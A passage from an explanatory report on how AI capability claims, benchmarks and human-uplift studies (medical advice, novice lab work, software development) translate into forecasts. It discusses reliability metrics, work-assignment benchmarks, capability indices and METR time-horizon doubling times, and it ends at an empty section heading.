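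### Anthropic's enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look.

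One copy of Claude found a row of short repeated sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so Anthropic claimed only the repeats and an additional protein as new. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

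Anthropic's scientists made a small but important contribution by choosing the enzyme family, supplying five examples and carrying out the laboratory experiments. They did not publish the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. This makes it hard to judge how much the instructions guided the model towards the result.

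Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude for much of that time and had shown it a draft manuscript about the enzymes. They had also analysed the same experimental data a year before Anthropic's agents did. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Mestre acknowledged that the overlap might be a coincidence.

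His account makes the finding more credible, because a second group had noticed the same repeats. But it undermines the claim that Claude was first, and it leaves open whether Claude worked out the answer itself. Even if Anthropic is right about the transcripts, Claude may have learned of the repeats in another way. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers some of these enzymes, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, though the filing may not have described the repeats. A full, ordered record of the agents' searches would help outsiders judge whether the agents followed evidence in the data or a hint from somewhere else.

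Selection matters less here than it did for Devin. A discovery has to happen only once if someone can check it, so a search in which 949 copies find nothing may still be worth paying for. But to predict how many discoveries such searches will produce next year, a forecaster needs to know how the other leads turned out.

### Measuring reliability directly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how consistently models answer easy questions. Google DeepMind and other Google teams released it in November 2026. Its 544 questions, some with pictures, come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

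The researchers collected widely shared posts about silly errors by AI systems, used them to draw up categories, and wrote new questions for each category. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and if it was simple, relatable and likely to make a failure look absurd.

The researchers report several scores for 18 models. The ordinary one, pass@1, is accuracy on single answers. Family pass@4 credits a model for succeeding at least once within a family, while family pass^4 requires it to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. The top five models scored as follows:

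| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single answers correct (pass@1) | 96–98% |
| At least one success in a family (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Consistent success in a family (family pass^4) | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

Weaker models had much larger gaps between occasional and consistent success. One succeeded at least once in more than 98% of question families but consistently in only 18.6%, so a demonstration of that model on these questions could easily look perfect.

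For the best models, most of the gap is expected at 97% accuracy per answer, since four independent answers would all be right only 89% of the time. The source of the errors is more informative, because visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that more computing effort will remove these errors.

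These scores also don't measure how often a model fails at everyday questions, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed, just as a presenter selects tasks that a model can do. Google says in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark in six months. Part of any such gain may come from the selection, because the researchers chose questions that the models of May and June had failed and didn't use later models to choose them.

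Other benchmarks still give credit for occasional success. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, counts a question as solved if any of a model's three answers is correct. A model with a 50% chance of getting each answer right would score 87.5% under that rule, but 12.5% if all three had to be correct.

A practical demonstration can include repeated attempts. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a success rate below about 78%, which a single success could not do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could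 be as high as 22%, but the gap between the two models would still be far too large to be luck. AISI tested versions without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from it.

### A checklist for demonstrations

- How many attempts did the presenter make, including abandoned ones and ones on other tasks? If nobody says, treat the demonstration as evidence that the task is possible, and assume little about reliability.
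- What did people do? Planning, hints, corrections and editing all count, as does choosing which output to keep.
- Who chose the task, and when? A task that outsiders set in advance is much better evidence about similar tasks than one the presenter picked after seeing what worked.
- Has anyone independent repeated it, with the same version of the system and on new examples?
- What did it cost in computing, staff time and later repairs, and how does that compare with the cost of having people do the work?

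## Whether high scores carry over to real work

To find out whether a high test score predicts useful work, researchers have to measure both for the same model. Studies in medicine, biology and software have come close to doing this, and the practical benefit was usually much smaller than the scores suggested. These studies mostly used models from 2024 or 2025. Several groups have since built benchmarks from whole work assignments, which newer models attempt on their own.

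### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems and imagined having them at home. They then said which conditions they suspected and what level of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted a large language model (LLM) from 2024, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

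The models did much better without people:

| Who gave the answer | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The participants without an assigned chatbot did better than those with one, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

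The table shows that information was lost at two points. Participants often left out symptoms when describing their case, and they often failed to pick out the right suggestion from the models' replies. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

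The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for the more practical question of what care to seek. The models alone answered that question correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them, who did about as well as the control group.

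Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions could have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. The small number of questions on some conditions (six for tinnitus) weakens this evidence, because small samples make correlations harder to detect. Forecasters usually want to know whether a model with a better exam score would help people more, but the study can't show this because it tested only three models.

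Using a language model to play the patient did not match real participants' results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

Even people with medical training may not get the full benefit of a language model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors who did not, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

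### Laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test asks expert-level questions about laboratory problems. Its creators reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 outscored about 94% of the expert virologists who took it. People worried that such a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, including o3. They chose the models partly for their results on the virology test, and the companies' biological safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

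Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore fits the data better than no benefit, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

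Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions does. When participants had to assemble DNA, the AI group submitted its first orders sooner but requested the right materials no more often than the other group, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

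### Software development

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) contrasts this trial with earlier studies, many of which used artificial tasks and found that AI made programmers faster. METR took real tasks from the developers' to-do lists and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

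These developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute than it might offer a newcomer. The result also covers only 16 people and the tools of early 2025. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, but METR called this "very weak evidence" because of selection effects. Selection is a growing problem for such trials. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to join a trial that makes them do half the tasks without it, so those who do join may be the ones who benefit least from AI.

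Company records offer larger samples but no random assignment. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. A forecaster who counted only finished changes would overestimate the benefit, because reviewing code and fixing problems also take work.

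Code can pass automatic tests such as those in SWE-bench and still be hard to maintain or break the project's conventions. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells Devin, grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page lists a version of FrontierCode with 132 tasks in real open-source projects.

### Benchmarks made from whole assignments

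Other benchmarks give the model a whole job and grade what it produces. Most of their makers have some commercial interest in the results.

OpenAI, which sells many of the models people test, released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks created by professionals who had 14 years' experience on average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. This benchmark uses projects from the freelance site Upwork.

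*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected assignments that more than 250 experts had already done in their own jobs. The University of California, Berkeley led the project, but its organizers include Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, another data company. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a benchmark made by people who had worked at companies such as Google and McKinsey. Artificial Analysis also works with companies whose models it ranks. In November 2026, for example, it launched another benchmark with Google DeepMind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GDPx, the newest of the five, comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip and AI industries. Under30CEO, a business website, reports that 14 outside partners supplied the GDPx tasks.

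| Benchmark | What a task contains | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A work product, with the necessary details supplied | Experts compare it with a professional's work | "approaching industry experts" (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project lasting hours or days | People judge the finished work | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | An assignment that takes an expert hours to weeks, often with specialist software | Mostly automatic checks against an expert's result | 24.0% of tasks (2026) |
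| AA-Briefcase | A report, spreadsheet or similar within a project lasting several weeks | Pass-or-fail criteria, plus comparisons with other models' work | Every criterion met on 3% of tasks (June 2026) |
| GDPx | A long assignment in a simulated workplace | Success on a single attempt, averaged over three | 12% (November 2026) |

These scores measure different things, so a model that gets 24% on one benchmark and 12% on another has not necessarily done worse on the second. GDPval measures whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, while most of the others measure whether it meets a fixed standard. Professionals might sometimes miss a requirement too, so a model's score of 3% does not mean that people would get 100%.

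SemiAnalysis argues that GDPval is too easy because each prompt contains everything the model needs, when finding that information is a large part of most jobs. It also reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time when grading GDPval tasks. SemiAnalysis has a rival benchmark to promote, but its first objection is good, and AA-Briefcase results support it.

The hardest part of Agents' Last Exam consists of the 38 tasks that most systems failed completely, so a score near zero partly reflects how the researchers chose them. The best systems scored 2.6%, which is one task. The figures have also changed since publication. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest tasks, but the revised paper reports 24.0% and zero.

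GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that mostly take minutes or hours. Sun and colleagues tested the same system on 105 of their own longer tasks that don't need graphical software, and it passed 23.3%. A forecaster who knew only the Terminal-Bench score would have badly overestimated how many of the longer tasks the system could finish.

### Where the gap comes from

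Exams and simple benchmarks give the model all the relevant information, whereas at work somebody has to find it. AA-Briefcase contains nearly 2,000 files, including exports with thousands of emails and chat messages, and some of the files contradict each other. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files a model had to read for each criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that required no files, but only about 40% of those that required five or more. Searching therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, though the models missed almost half of the criteria even when they didn't have to search.

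GDPx requires even more searching. In one of its finance assignments, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in roughly 2,000 files. Almost every model scored zero in finance and in law. If the best model also scored zero in both, its 12% average across eleven equally weighted fields means it averaged nearly 15% in the other nine.

Real assignments also leave much unsaid. An accountant knows which checks a client expects without being given a list, and may notice when the request itself makes no sense. In a study by Sun and colleagues, about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often wrote a quick script when an expert would have used specialist software. Artificial Analysis similarly found that weaker models tended to miss files or hand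 in unusable work, while stronger ones more often overlooked some of the requirements. Working faster or more carefully would do little to help if the model has misunderstood what the client wants.

Tasks with many steps are harder to finish because one mistake near the end can waste all the earlier work. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues followed progress through 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. AI helped with the early steps, but it hardly changed how many people finished the whole sequence.

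Most jobs also involve working with other people, which exams seldom test. In the medical study, the model had to get the facts from someone who did not know which facts mattered, and then persuade that person to take the right suggestion seriously. A model could improve at this by asking better questions, even if its medical knowledge stayed the same.

Strict grading accounts for another part of the gap. Agents' Last Exam gives partial credit in its average scores but not in its pass rates, so the two can be compared. These are the results for GPT-5.5 in Codex:

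| Difficulty | Tasks passed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0% | 11.2% |

The pass rate leaves out a good deal of useful work that the model did on the easiest tasks. The model scored low on the hardest tasks even with partial credit. Partial-credit scoring can be strict, because many tasks give zero if a basic requirement fails, for example if a cutting tool would collide with something on its way to the workpiece.

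Whether an imperfect assistant is useful depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a person needs *T* hours to do a task and *r* hours to check the AI's version, and does the whole task themselves whenever the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time is:

> *r* + (1 − *p*)·*T*

This is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*T*. If a job takes eight hours and checking takes one, the AI saves time at any success rate above 12.5%. A 24% pass rate could then be quite valuable. The calculation is cautious because it assumes a failed attempt is worthless. Patwardhan and colleagues analyzed GDPval in a similar way but in more detail, and saw potential for models under human supervision to save time and money.

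But the formula also assumes that the person can recognize a good answer, which novices often can't. In the medical study, 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers. Participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

### Jobs that the benchmarks leave out

A model can do well on every published benchmark and still be untested on most of the work in a given job. Sun and colleagues divided computer-based work into 55 fields and used a language model to help sort existing benchmarks into them. MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, covered 26 fields, GDPval 16, the Remote Labor Index 14 and SWE-bench 5. Even together, 16 major benchmarks left 13 fields uncovered. The researchers had an incentive to show gaps that their own benchmark fills, and their count doesn't measure how well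 a benchmark covers each field. Their classification also omits industries whose main work is physical, so it would hardly include nursing or plumbing.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds the same imbalance with another method. Benchmarks give little coverage to management and law, although people in those fields do most of their work on computers. The paper also finds that benchmarks overemphasize looking up information and using a computer, and neglect dealing with other people. A high average score can therefore come mostly from the well-covered skills, and a forecast based on it could greatly overstate how much a manager's job will change.

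Some newer benchmarks cover the neglected fields. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and criticizes earlier tests of AI agents as narrow and contrived. The company behind it, Mercor, makes money by connecting experts with AI developers, so it gains if developers decide they need more tasks written by experts. The near-zero law and finance scores on GDPx are still a reason to take the criticism seriously.

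Some of these gaps may exist because jobs are hard to test. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had an AI model review 2,058 core tasks in management, finance and business, and computing. The model judged that it could test only 149 of them, about 7%, with text alone and no tools. A text-only exam therefore provides little evidence of how a model would do most of the work in these occupations.

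### How quickly the newest models are improving

Defenders of test scores can fairly say that the human studies are out of date. The medical study finished in October 2024, and the participants in METR's trial used tools that most serious programmers would not choose today. How much a newer model would help depends on what went wrong in each study. In the laboratory trial, the models gave incorrect DNA sequences, so a model that gets these right should help directly. In the medical study, the models already named a relevant condition almost 95% of the time when tested without users, so more medical knowledge could add little. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users will do better too.

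Scores on work-like tests are also rising fast. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler found that models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% on their automatically written work exams, while those released in 2025 averaged 66%. Their choice of models could explain part of the difference, since they tested only 13 and several of the older ones were small, cheap versions. Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly linear improvement on GDPval.

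The most recent evidence comes from AA-Briefcase, where Artificial Analysis gives each model an Elo rating. In chess, where the scale comes from, the gap between two players' ratings indicates how often the stronger one should win. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is rated 1653, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, is rated 1811. A 158-point lead ordinarily means winning about 71% of the time, but this is only a rough guide because the AA-Briefcase rating also includes the share of criteria a model meets. By early December, Opus 5's best entry had fallen to 15th place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was 112 points ahead of Fable 5.1, released in September.

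These are large gains for a few months, but an Elo rating doesn't measure how much of the work a model can finish. A model could be rated far above the others and still fail most assignments. The version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis now runs has the same limitation, because it also ranks models by Elo. A forecaster needs an up-to-date version of the 3% figure from June to tell whether the newest models are close to doing a whole project well.

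Agents' Last Exam does report the share of tasks completed, and its results show how much the apparent rate of progress can depend on the scaffold. The table gives the overall pass rates of two successive OpenAI models in three scaffolds. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, and ALE-Claw is the Berkeley team's simplified version of it.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | 16.8 points |
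| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 11.2 points |
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.6 points |

The success rate more than tripled from one model to the next in Codex but barely changed in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 could evidently do much more than it did in Codex, so most of the improvement there may come from a better match between the model and the software. That is real progress for Codex users, but a forecaster who extended the Codex trend to the next model would be assuming there was another poor match to fix.

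## How scores become a trend and a date

Before extending a line through past scores to predict a date, a forecaster has to choose a scale, find something else to measure once a benchmark gets too easy, and decide what level counts as having the capability. Some of these choices can move the date by more than a year.

### Why straight lines fail on percentages

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 80% in a year. A straight line adds another 30 points the next year and predicts 110%, which is impossible. The usual remedy is to work with the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. If they grow fourfold again, they reach 16 to 1, which is a score of about 94%. Statisticians call the logarithm of the odds the logit:

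> logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. Another step of the same size gives 2.77, which converts back to 94%.

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%. This is reasonable because both steps roughly halve the ratio of errors to correct answers, but few benchmarks have enough questions to measure the first step. The logit also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but lucky guesses raise the minimum and broken questions lower the maximum, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. A logit line that ignores this lower maximum will predict scores that models can't legitimately reach.

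A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

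The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early score may have been too low. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model deserved credit for all of them, it would have scored less than 50%, so most of the rise must be real.

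A saturated test puts only a lower limit on a model's ability. A model that solves 43 out of 43 problems could have any success rate above about 93%, at 95% confidence, and a much better model released a year later could not score any higher. Similarly, a weak model and a very weak one both score zero at the bottom of the scale. Between those extremes, forecasters got little more than a year of useful data from Tier 4, which is too little to support a good forecast several years ahead.

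### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

If several models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, a statistician can use them to connect the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 38 benchmarks. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They assumed that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

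> P(correct) = σ(*a*·(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the latent capability score the method is meant to find for the model. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope *a* is how quickly scores rise as capability grows. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, because such a test separates models over a wide range of capability. σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability and undoes the logit. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%.

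Take an easy benchmark with *D* = 1 and a hard one with *D* = 3, both with *a* = 2. A model with *C* = 2 scores σ(2 × (2 − 1)) = σ(2), or 88%, on the easy one. The other scores follow in the same way:

| | Easy benchmark (*D* = 1) | Hard benchmark (*D* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with *C* = 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model with *C* = 3 | 98% | 50% |

The better model gains 10 points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one, yet both gains reflect the same one-unit improvement. Once the researchers know each benchmark's difficulty and slope, they can place a model that has taken only one of them. A score of 50% on the hard benchmark puts the model at *C* = 3.

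Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *a* beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 published and in-house scores from 179 models. If every model had taken every test, there would be about five times as many scores. They left out any model with results on three tests or fewer, because it would do little to place the tests on a common scale. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* would not change any prediction, so they fixed the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. They also set WinoGrande's slope to 1.

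The model contains no dates, but the scores of the leading systems rose in a fairly straight line over time. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available score rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line three years and projected a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. The paper gives the projected gain as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, so the projection is only approximate.

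They called the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives progress. When they allowed the trend line one change in slope, the slope rose in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Extending the faster rate from GPT-5 gives about 4.7 in October 2028 rather than 4.3. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses different units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Based on the paper's scores for the same models, one of its units equals about 23 ECI points, so the projected rate is roughly 13 ECI points a year. Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or nearly 16 points a year. The projection would have put the best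 model at about 164 by then. Progress has been about a quarter faster than projected and almost exactly as fast as the rate since April 2024. If it continues at 16 points a year, models will reach the level projected for October 2028 about seven months early.

Growth may have sped up further inside at least one company. METR spent August to October 2026 at Anthropic with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The growth rate of the public ECI has not come close to doubling, possibly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single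 jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the growth rate.

METR also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

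A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Kearns's argument that such a factor may largely reflect model size also applies here. Contamination, broken questions and differences in scaffolds in the underlying benchmarks affect the scale too.

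The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate, which is a particular problem for forecasting. If every model scores close to zero, the data can show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest on their list. If the estimate of *D* is too high, the forecast date for solving the benchmark will be too late.

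### How METR measures a time horizon

It is hard to say what a capability score of 4.4 means for anyone's job. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR arrives at it in six steps:

1. It assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering and research, that a program can score automatically. The suite from January 2026 has 228.
2. It has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. Where it has no such record, it estimates the time.
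3. It runs a model on the tasks and records how often the model succeeds at each.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time gets longer.
5. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.
6. It plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and works out how long the horizon takes to double.

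The curve in step 4 has the same form as the one for latent capability:

> P(success) = σ(*b*·(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the steepness. Ability is the logarithm of *H*, and difficulty is the logarithm of *t*. The main difference from the Epoch AI approach is that METR bases a task's difficulty on human time instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

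Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and *b* is 0.6. It succeeds at 86% of 1-hour tasks, 65% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 97 minutes. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. An 8-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in a working day.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar doesn't show whether a model performs reliably, and that the 80% version of METR's graph looks much less alarming. He is right about the level of the horizon, but his objection is weaker against its growth rate, because the 80% horizon has risen at a similar pace. In the example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% one. If horizons double every four months, the model's successors will reach 8 hours at 80% reliability about nine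 months later. But a forecaster who needs 99% reliability has to go much further down the curve, where METR has published no trend.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's tasks and its estimates of how long they take humans. He argues that the tasks rarely involve scarce resources or other agents, and that mistakes in them seldom do lasting damage. He also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small, unrepresentative, and drawn largely from its own circle. If those people were slow, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged if they were slow by the same factor on short and long tasks. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem, because newer models' horizons depend on the longest tasks, which have the weakest human data. In its January revision of the measure, METR (2026) reported human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks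 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26.

Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against METR's horizons and found a close relation (*R*² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their conversion formula is:

> horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·*C* − 4.58)

The formula gives about three hours for GPT-5 and about 1,900 hours, nearly a year of forty-hour weeks, for the projected score of 4.4 in October 2028. The paper reports 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, which roughly agrees with the formula only if a week means all 168 hours. The formula is also very sensitive at this level, where an error of 0.1 in the capability score changes the horizon by about 45%.

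### Current doubling times

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and which version of the task suite METR used. These are its figures from January 2026:

| Models released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the pre-2023 models on the new suite, so both figures in the first row use the old values for them.

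The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Changing the task suite made growth since 2023 look noticeably faster, though the models were the same. The estimated horizon fell by 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and by 57% for a later version, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. In March it corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast date by only about six weeks.

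More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives 4 to 4.5 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that METR's November update puts it at roughly 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand but fits the others.

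A forecaster still has to decide whether the recent rate will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Once this spending makes up a sizable share of their total, it can no longer grow much faster than the total. The argument is plausible, though the November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet. A slowdown would be hard to detect quickly because the newest horizons are the least certain.

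### When the tasks run out

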